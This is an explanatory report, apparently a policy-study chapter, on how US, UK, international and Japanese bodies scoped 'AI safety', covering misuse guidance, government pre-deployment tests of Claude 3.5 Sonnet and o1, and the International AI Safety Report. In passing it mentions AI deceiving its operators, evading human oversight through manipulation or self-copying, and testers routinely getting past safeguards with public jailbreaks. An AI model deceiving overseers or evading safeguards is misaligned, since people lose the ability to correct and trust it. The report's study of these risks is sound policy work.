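The same test of intent leaves out most of the risk of losing control of AI. A model that deceived its operators without anyone asking it to would be malfunctioning, and the guidance does not cover malfunctions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about this danger, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but noted that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on models that do not share their makers'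 aims.

Kelly had hoped to finish the guidance in 2024. Instead, the institute published a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adds appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and includes "national security" in the description of what misuse might harm, which the first draft did not.

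The second draft no longer names bias, discrimination and hallucination as exclusions, but it still does not cover bias. It states more generally that it does not address every important risk, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. The draft also cites Biden's executive order as part of its basis. Trump revoked that order on 20 January, nearly two months before the deadline for comments.

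### The tests that the White House wanted

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary safety testing. The memorandum defined AI safety broadly enough to include accidental discrimination, but its testing instructions gave some risks much more weight than others.

In a memorandum, the White House told the institute to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a system's ability to act without human direction. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks. The White House also said that testing should, "as appropriate", address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including those involving privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression.

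So the memorandum did make discrimination part of the institute's safety testing, which the executive order had barely done. But the deadlines that follow show what the White House considered urgent. Within 180 days, or by 22 April 2025, the institute had to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release for threats to national security. It had to find out whether a model could:

- help with cyberattacks;
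- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour on its own;
- automate the development of other models with these abilities.

The memorandum sets no deadline for testing models for bias and no minimum number to test. It does require guidance for developers on "societal risks", but its examples, the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people, are again deliberate harms.

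Other agencies received related tasks. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI could assist cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. All agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to rules on secrecy. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and how good its methods were.

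Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told FedScoop that the White House memorandum took a "very, very broad view" of national security. He was referring to the range of agencies involved, from the military to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. That breadth may have helped the institute, because it gave a small office in a standards agency a clear role among much more powerful departments.

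On 20 November 2024, the institute announced Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce it chaired to coordinate work on these risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it brought together experts from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, ten national laboratories, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

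None of the taskforce's founding members enforced civil rights or consumer protection law. This fits the taskforce's name, but the institute had no comparable group for the risks to rights that the memorandum also mentions. TRAINS continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Its first results came from testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. The testing was finished by the time Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, two days before the White House asked for tests of this kind in the national security memorandum.

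NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on 19 November, gives the main findings. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared the new model with three others: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. Researchers asked the models questions, had experts probe their abilities, and tried to break their safeguards.

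For many tasks, the researchers turned the model into an agent. A program described the task and the available software tools to the model, which reasoned in writing and then proposed an action. The program carried out the action in an isolated computing environment, showed the model the result and asked for its next step. This continued until the agent succeeded or ran out of steps.

On some tasks, researchers gave an agent several attempts and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked. This is a reasonable way to measure danger when an attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked and try again. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

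#### Biology and hacking

The American researchers tested Claude on biology with part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables from scientific papers. With access to biological software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. That result was a good reason not to test a model only by itself, since users can add tools too. The British institute did not publish its own findings on biology.

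In the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 of 40 public challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. A gap of one challenge means very little. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a model that solves 32.5% of 40 challenges, this comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{40}} \approx 0.074,$$

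or about 7 percentage points. The difference between the two models was only 2.5 points.

#### Safeguards

The clearest finding was that researchers could usually get past the safeguards. The American researchers succeeded in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the British researchers routinely succeeded too. Both institutes noted that other AI systems had the same weakness, and that a company may have protections beyond the ones they tested.

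The researchers added that people often disagree about which requests are harmful, and that standards differ between companies and between the US and the UK. They therefore had no agreed definition of harm even for misuse, where the two governments' priorities were closest.

The full technical report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), begins with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether Claude was "safe or appropriate for release", because the tests covered only "a narrow set of domains". This limit matters because readers might take a test by a "safety institute" as a certificate of safety. The researchers also had access to the model for only a short time, and expected users to find more ways to improve its performance and defeat its safeguards.

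### Testing o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results 13 days later. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers three of the same four areas, leaving out safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Kelly had described this kind of expertise in July.

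The table gives the main scores for both models. The comparison models for o1 included the upgraded Claude.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
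| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Overall, o1 did about as well as the models already on the market. The main exception was the American hacking test, where it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. In the British hacking test, it did worse than the best comparison model. These opposite results suggest that the scores depended heavily on the choice of tasks, and that a single score for "cyber capability" would be misleading.

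The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Researchers adapted their agents to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. This is a serious problem for tests meant to warn governments about dangerous abilities, because a model that fails for a trivial reason can look safer than it is.

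The tests of software and AI development are the most relevant to the risk of losing control, since AI that can improve other AI might speed up progress beyond what people can manage. NIST gave a more modest reason for them, which was that a model that cannot complete a task itself might still help build software that can. Neither exercise had a category for whether a model deceives its operators or resists correction, although the memorandum had called for tests of malicious behaviour that a model carries out on its own.

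Neither exercise had a category for discrimination or privacy. OpenAI did test o1, its own model, for bias, and reported this work under safety evaluations, along with tests for hallucinations and resistance to jailbreaks. It therefore used a wider meaning of "safety" in its testing than the two government institutes did. Neither institute published an independent check of OpenAI's bias results.

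## Which harms did the International AI Safety Report cover, and which did it leave out?

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 covers only the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but a wide range of harms. Its 13 risk chapters run from biological weapons to copyright. The February 2026 edition has eight. It drops the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, along with two on economic power, and adds one on human autonomy. The stated reasons explain some of these changes better than others.

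### Who chose the scope

The governments at Bletchley asked for the report but did not decide what went into it. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, which included people from government and industry. The United States chose Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official. China chose Yi Zeng, who had chaired a discussion at Bletchley, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

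In his foreword to the interim report of May 2024, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting on a full draft. The writers had the final say on how to handle the comments. Panel members who still disagreed could have their objections printed at the back, and only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and consulted very few civil society groups. Both had more say in the full version. Its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Marietje Schaake, who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley, was a senior adviser, and Shannon Vallor, another critic of the summit's agenda, gave feedback. The involvement of people who had wanted a wider agenda at Bletchley may help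 to explain the report's breadth.

### One kind of AI

The January 2025 report covers general-purpose AI "at least as capable as today's most advanced" and future systems that might be more capable. It gives GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as examples. This scope is close to what the UK government meant by "frontier AI", and the report's glossary treats "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI" as near equivalents.

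The International AI Safety Report said it covered only general-purpose AI because this kind of AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. The interim report had also cited a lack of time. The final report, published in January 2025, dropped that reason but kept the limit, so time was probably never the main reason. Bengio had already written, in a note at the end of the interim report, that he was confident the limit was right, although he admitted that it was hard to separate any group of AI systems cleanly from the rest.

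The International AI Safety Report leaves out harms from narrow AI because of the type of system that causes them, regardless of their severity. It says that narrow AI can "pose significant risks", and gives biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as examples. Critics of the Bletchley summit had complained about the neglect of much the same harms.

The International AI Safety Report applied the limit loosely. Its chapter on jobs describes narrow AI that assigns tasks and monitors workers in warehouses and call centres. It also cites a study of the four months after ChatGPT's release, which found that the chatbot had cut the number of writing jobs on one online labour market by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. By the end of 2024, that version of ChatGPT was far behind the best models. A report that kept strictly to the most advanced systems would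 have had little evidence of real harm to discuss, because people take time to adopt a model and researchers take time to measure the effects.

The report leaves out several other subjects:

- **Autonomous weapons.** The writers mention lethal autonomous weapon systems as one military use of narrow AI and leave them to other forums. None of the 13 risk chapters is about military AI.
- **Benefits.** The writers called the benefits of general-purpose AI "vast" but did not assess them fully. They warned that policymakers would need to weigh benefits as well as risks.
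- **The effects of regulation.** The report does not discuss how different approaches to regulation might speed up or slow down the development of AI.

### The thirteen risks

The table lists every risk chapter in the January 2025 report. The page counts come from its table of contents and are approximate.

| Category | Chapter | Pages | Examples of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | 5 | Deepfake pornography, fraud with cloned voices |
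| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | 5 | Persuasive political content on a large scale |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | 7 | Faster or easier cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | Instructions for reproducing known weapons |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | 4 | False medical or legal advice |
| Malfunctions | Bias | 8 | Discrimination by race, age or political opinion |
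| Malfunctions | Loss of control | 10 | AI that operates outside anyone's control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | 9 | Job losses, lower wages |
| Systemic risks | Global divide in AI research | 4 | Dependence on a few countries |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | One flaw that disrupts many banks or hospitals |
| Systemic risks | Environment | 11 | Use of energy, water and raw materials |
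| Systemic risks | Privacy | 5 | Leaks of personal information |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | 5 | Use of creative work without consent or payment |

Another section covers how these risks change when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies or ensure they all receive safety updates.

The chapter on the environment is the longest, slightly longer than the one on loss of control. Systemic risks take up 39 of the 87 pages, or about 45%. Length is only a rough guide to importance, but the International AI Safety Report clearly does more than mention these wider harms alongside weapons and hacking.

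The International AI Safety Report covered job loss and copyright. It linked job loss to physical harm, citing evidence that people who lose their jobs involuntarily face a 50–100% higher risk of death within the following year. Those who find new work may earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years. These figures come from job losses in general, so they show how badly losing a job to AI could harm someone, but not how many people will lose one. Economists disagreed about how many would, and many expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses.

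Copyright is less directly linked to safety. Companies that fear lawsuits disclose less about their training data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study the safety of their models. Market concentration is partly a technical risk, because if many hospitals rely on one company's model, a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

The three categories give little indication of how strong the evidence was. The International AI Safety Report classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. It described biased outputs as a well-established harm, while some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely within several years. Malicious use included scams, which were already common, and biological attacks, although making a biological weapon still required substantial resources and expertise that a model could not supply.

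### Safety in the glossary

The report's January 2025 glossary has no entry for AI safety as a field. It defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and gives three examples of such outputs: giving users dangerous information, being used for "nefarious purposes", and having expensive malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

The glossary's definition of safety fits malicious use and malfunctions well but systemic risks poorly. If a model put a thousand copywriters out of work by writing good advertisements, it would be safe under this definition because none of the advertisements would be harmful in itself. The chapter on jobs would still count the job losses as a risk.

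The wording changed with every edition:

| Edition | How the glossary defines safety |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | "The protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population" |
| January 2025 | "The property of avoiding harmful outputs" |
| February 2026 | The property of "being unlikely to cause harm", through misuse or malfunctions |

The interim definition covers safety and security together and is about people, so it can easily include unemployment or a loss of privacy. From January 2025, the glossary defines safety as a property of a machine. The 2026 wording is slightly broader than the 2025 wording because it refers to harm in general, not only to harmful outputs, but it still mentions only misuse and malfunctions. Neither later definition clearly covers all three of the report's categories.

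### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report defines systemic risks as broad risks to society from the development and spread of general-purpose AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems". According to its glossary, the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, to mean risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact.

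These meanings are nearly opposite, because the report's depends on how widely people use AI and the EU's depends on what the most capable models can do. A new model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would plausibly pose a systemic risk under EU law, but the report puts that danger under malicious use. If thousands of companies replaced their clerks with ordinary chatbots, the report would class the job losses as systemic. Those losses would be hard to fit into the EU's definition if older and weaker models could do the work.

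Some cases could meet both definitions. If many banks relied on one highly capable model and it failed, the damage would come partly from the model's wide use and partly from the abilities that led the banks to adopt it. In general, though, the report's chapters on weapons, hacking and loss of control cover more of what EU law means by systemic risk than the chapters headed "systemic risks" do.

### From the interim report to the full one

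The interim report had the same 13 risks in the same three categories, although some names changed. "Dual use science risks", for example, became "biological and chemical attacks". The risk chapters grew from about 22 pages to 87. The final report added the discussion of open-weight models and moved the general causes of risk, such as competition between companies, to the part on managing risks.

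Bengio had promised in his closing note to say more about the environment and about the "AI divide" between countries, and he largely kept the promise. The interim report covered the environment in two pages at most, and the full report covered it in about 11.

#### Ireland's objections

Seoighe, who worked for Ireland's national science funding agency, thought the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". Although the report said that the future of AI was not fixed, he worried that readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

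He also thought the report left out too much. He wanted future editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to include the range of regulations that might reduce the risks to society. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments, which organisations can carry out before they develop or deploy an AI system, "a significant omission".

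The two complaints are compatible but would be hard to satisfy together. More chapters on harms to schools and elections would probably make the report gloomier, unless it also covered more solutions. The writers had ruled out much discussion of solutions by deciding not to comment on policy.

The interim report contains no direct reply to Seoighe. The closest is Bengio's closing note, in which he wanted the next version to be more comprehensive but warned of "trade-offs between breadth, depth, and the coverage of evidence". The full report has no chapter on education or human rights assessments, and it covers democracy mainly through the manipulation of public opinion. On tone, its key findings include the statement that "AI does not happen to us" and a warning that uncertainty can encourage fatalism. These may have been a response to critics like Seoighe, although the interim report had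 ended on a similar thought.

### The updates of late 2025

The full International AI Safety Report covers evidence published up to 5 December 2024. Between that date and the report's publication in January, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear o3's results in mind when they read the risk assessments.

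To avoid falling behind again, the team began to publish short updates between the main editions. The First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, concentrated on subjects with substantial new evidence. Its introduction names cyberattacks, the oversight of AI systems, AI's influence on people's beliefs, and jobs, but not bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. The foreword adds biological risks. The selection looks like an early version of the 2026 list, but in October the team was choosing the subjects that had changed most and had not announced a narrower scope.

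The Second Key Update, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published in November under the same main title, covers ways to manage risks and contains no new list of harms. It describes two goals for technical safeguards, which are to prevent misuse and to prevent malfunctions. These goals reasonably omit systemic risks, because a developer can train a model to refuse a request for malware, but no filter on the model's answers will stop an employer from replacing staff with the model. The update leaves it to the 2026 report to cover measures that make society more resilient.

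### The narrower report of February 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second full edition to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The panel, which provided "technical feedback only", still had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, though the printed list of nominating countries does not name the United States.

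Comparing the tables of contents shows where the cuts fell.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4 chapters, 26 pages | 4 chapters, 26 pages |
| Malfunctions | 3 chapters, 22 pages | 2 chapters, 13 pages |
| Systemic risks | 6 chapters, 39 pages | 2 chapters, 12 pages |

The later report kept the four chapters on malicious use and those on reliability, loss of control and jobs, under slightly different titles. It dropped six chapters, on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. It acknowledges its narrower scope in a footnote, which lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics the earlier report also addressed but does not mention the global divide or market concentration.

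The only new risk chapter is about human autonomy, people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and to act on them. Early evidence suggested that relying on AI tools could weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's answers without checking them. The chapter also covers "AI companion" apps, which had tens of millions of users. A small share of these users showed signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. The UK AI Safety Institute had planned to study similar psychological effects in 2024.

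#### The reasons for the cuts

Bengio wrote in the foreword that the team had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". He thought a careful scientific review was most useful where uncertainty was high, and he wanted the report to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel.

The International AI Safety Report's introduction explains its choice of which harms to cover by describing an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. According to the report, this dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so a report meant to help with it should concentrate on those areas.

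The second edition also cites the Bletchley Declaration to justify its narrower scope. It quotes the statement that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, and contrasts these with the declaration's "broader" concerns about human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. This is a reasonable reading of the declaration, but it cannot have required the narrower scope, because the 2025 edition covered both groups of risks under the same Bletchley mandate.

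The argument from uncertainty explains some of the cuts well, since researchers had documented biased outputs for years and copyright is largely a matter for courts and legislators. But the later report did not apply it consistently. It kept the chapter on scams and fake intimate images, although its introduction noted that harms from AI-generated media "now have robust empirical evidence". It dropped market concentration, even though nobody knew what would happen if a few AI systems came to support much of the economy. It also dropped bias, after the January 2025 report had described new evidence of subtler forms of it.

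The two remaining systemic risks also fit the new scope awkwardly. The report is supposed to cover risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but in the 2026 glossary, systemic risks come from the ways AI changes people, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Better models could certainly make job losses worse, but a companion app can make someone lonelier without using the most capable model.

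Discrimination still counts as a safety problem under the 2026 report's glossary, although the report no longer has a chapter on it. A model that rejects women for jobs when its developer did not want it to has malfunctioned and caused harm, so it is unsafe under the glossary's definition. British officials had treated bias in much the same way at Bletchley.

In his foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was "closely tied to inclusion", and called for fair access to computing power and data. He also listed the concentration of power among the challenges in the report. The 2025 edition had chapters on unequal access and market concentration, but the 2026 edition had neither chapter.

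#### Who covers the rest

The safety report's decision to leave some harms to others is easier to defend if others are working on them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about five months after the narrower safety report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN report covers seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he was well placed to know what the UN would cover.

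This arrangement is stronger than the one at Bletchley, where officials left bias and misinformation partly to forums that did not include China. The UN panel's work is available to every government. The panel can also cover much of what the safety report dropped, since bias and privacy would both fit under human rights. The two reports still overlap, because the UN panel also covers human autonomy and the security risks of AI. Copyright does not clearly fit any of the panel's seven areas, though the panel could discuss it under the economy or culture.

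## How did the Seoul summit and other governments define AI safety?

The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 made AI safety one of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity, but did not define it. They named two kinds of "severe" risk: AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. Governments acting on their own differed considerably on what AI safety covers. Japan's institute includes fairness and privacy, Chinese standards include threats to the political system, and the EU has a short list of risks similar to the Bletchley Declaration's.

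### Three goals instead of one

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement on the second. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. In the declaration, leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and ask that international discussions of AI cover all three.

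The Bletchley summit was only about safety, so officials had to either treat a concern as a safety issue or refer it to another forum. The ministers at Seoul could also place a concern under innovation or inclusivity.

| Concern | Where the ministers put it |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Safety |
| AI that evades human oversight | Safety |
| Privacy | Safety, with personal data protection also under innovation |
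| Copyright | Innovation |
| AI's use of energy and resources | Innovation |
| New skills for workers | Innovation |
| Digital divides within and between countries | Inclusivity |
| Bias, disinformation and cyberattacks | Not named |

The interim International AI Safety Report, published four days before the summit, treats copyright, the environment and the gap between countries as risks. The ministers mostly presented the same subjects as conditions for sharing in AI's benefits. For example, in a passage about keeping innovation sustainable, they asked developers to consider their "potential environmental footprint".

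The ministers' omission of bias is surprising, because the Bletchley Declaration had listed both fairness and bias mitigation. They called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" from current as well as frontier systems, and they wanted vulnerable groups to benefit from AI. But inclusion is different from fair treatment, since a bank could offer its chatbot in every language its customers speak and still deny some of them loans because of their race.

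### What made a risk "severe"

The ministers described the gravest risks more specifically than the governments at Bletchley had. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also saw severe risks in a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which it might do by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

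These are again misuse and loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned only "unintended issues of control", whereas the Seoul statement describes behaviour that a laboratory could test for. The Seoul statement is narrower on misuse. It doesn't mention cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was one of the two fields that had especially worried governments at Bletchley. It also mentions only non-state actors, so a government that used AI to build chemical weapons would not fit the example. The ministers referred to the treaties banning such weapons, which bind states.

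The ministers left "severe" undefined but planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The agreement was to start work, and it set no number or test. The ministers thought relevant factors might include a system's safeguards, its reach and the setting in which people use it. On those criteria, a moderate harm to millions of people could perhaps qualify as severe, but both of the ministers' examples involve extreme dangers.

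China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministerial statement. It had agreed to the vaguer Bletchley text six months earlier.

### The companies' promises

On the first day of the summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

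Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the French summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, asks each company to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them;
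3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
4. in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if it cannot do so.

The commitments did not list any severe risks. Each company had to take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but made the final choice itself. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitments while monitoring different risks.

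The commitments also defined frontier AI more narrowly than the Bletchley Declaration had. They repeated its wording about "highly capable general-purpose AI models" but omitted its clause on narrow AI, and they applied only to models that met this definition. A company that made only a specialised protein-design tool would have had no duties under them, even if the tool could help someone design a toxin.

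The companies also addressed wider harms, though outside their main promises, affirming that they would "prioritize research on societal risks" and help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. They attached thresholds, and the promise to stop, only to severe risks.

Comments in the press release suggest that people read the deal differently. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed "red lines" beyond which AI would be unacceptably dangerous to public safety. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which signed the deal, was encouraged by a growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias. Gomez was describing the wider debate as much as the commitments, which do not mention bias.

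### What the institutes could test together

In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders also declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Italy and Germany were not among the initial members, although they had signed the annex, and that Kenya joined without having signed it.

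The network's mission statement does not define safety. In the passages quoted in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members aim for "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" and a "general understanding of and approach to AI safety globally". They agreed to work together on research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries.

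The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) uses "advanced AI systems" to cover frontier AI, dual-use foundation models, general-purpose AI models and advanced generative AI. This let members avoid arguing over terms, since British, American and European officials could each keep their own. The members wanted assessments to consider "a broad range of potential and existing real-world harms", including the effects of adopting AI on a large scale. But each member could decide which risks to assess first and kept the "flexibility" to follow its own rules.

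The network's first research agenda was on synthetic content, and governments and charities committed more than $11 million to it. Its examples of harm were child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, fraud and impersonation. Biden's executive order had also treated most of these as safety issues. These harms were probably an easy choice, because hardly any government would defend them and they were already happening in every member country.

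The members' joint tests were less ambitious.

| Results published | Subjects |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

The November exercise was a trial of testing methods. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public questions. Their results for school mathematics initially differed by more than five percentage points, and Singapore's score was 89.9%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The three teams compared their code and found they had set different limits on the length of answers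 and different rules for reading them. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The gap on reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team scored the model at 82.7% and the British team at 73.3%, largely because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model and had it reason step by step. Neither team had made a mistake, but the gap complicated the plan to agree on thresholds for severe risk, because a model could be above a threshold in one country's test and below it in another's.

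The February exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July the members moved on to AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full account of that exercise, describes Singapore-led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK-led work on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

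None of the three exercises focused mainly on biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination. For biological weapons, secrecy is a likely reason, since American testers relied on experts with classified knowledge. Secrecy would not explain the lack of focus on discrimination, which the British institute had already tested for in its career-advice experiment.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who did what in the three exercises, found no later exercise published by the network. By then, the network had dropped "safety" from its name. Some members continued testing in pairs. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested how agents handle private data in 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They looked for accidental leaks with no attacker involved, and treated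 privacy as a safety problem.

### Fairness and privacy in Japan's definition

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and published a guide to evaluation that September. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) defines AI safety as a state that maintains "safety and fairness" to reduce societal risks, along with privacy protection, security and transparency, all on a "human-centric" basis. The guide treats these as six key elements:

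- **Human-centric.** AI should not violate human rights.
- **Safety.** AI should not harm people's lives, bodies, minds or property, or the environment.
- **Fairness.** Developers and users should try to eliminate "unfair and harmful bias and discrimination".
- **Privacy protection.** They should respect privacy and obey the relevant laws.
- **Ensuring security.** Nobody should be able to alter or stop an AI system's behaviour without authorisation.
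- **Transparency.** People should be able to verify a system and get reasonable information about it.

"Safety" is therefore only one part of "AI Safety", as the guide notes. This is because the six elements come from Japan's general guidelines for businesses that use AI, and they closely resemble the traits that NIST groups under "trustworthy" AI. Japanese officials used "AI safety" for roughly what American officials called trustworthiness. For example, biased software that harms nobody physically can be safe under NIST's definition, but it doesn't meet Japan's definition of AI safety.

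The guide lists physical, psychological and economic risks among societal risks, citing the British institute's founding paper. Japan thus adopted part of the broad British definition and went further by naming fairness and privacy in its own definition.

Its ten subjects for evaluation also go well beyond weapons and hacking, and include toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, privacy, explainability and data quality. An update in March 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), added examples for models that handle images, such as whether a model asked for pictures of engineers mostly produces men, and whether it will give a stranger's name and address from a photograph of their face. The institute revised the guide again in July 2026 to cover AI agents, and kept the same definition.

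The guide concentrates on systems built on large language models and mainly on direct harm to "end users". It leaves wider effects on society for later because experts had not agreed how to evaluate them. When a company uses a chatbot to sort job applications, the end user is arguably the recruiter, and the rejected applicant may never see the system. Bias against that applicant would fall within Japan's definition of AI safety but could be outside the main focus of the guide's evaluations.

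### One Chinese word for safety and security

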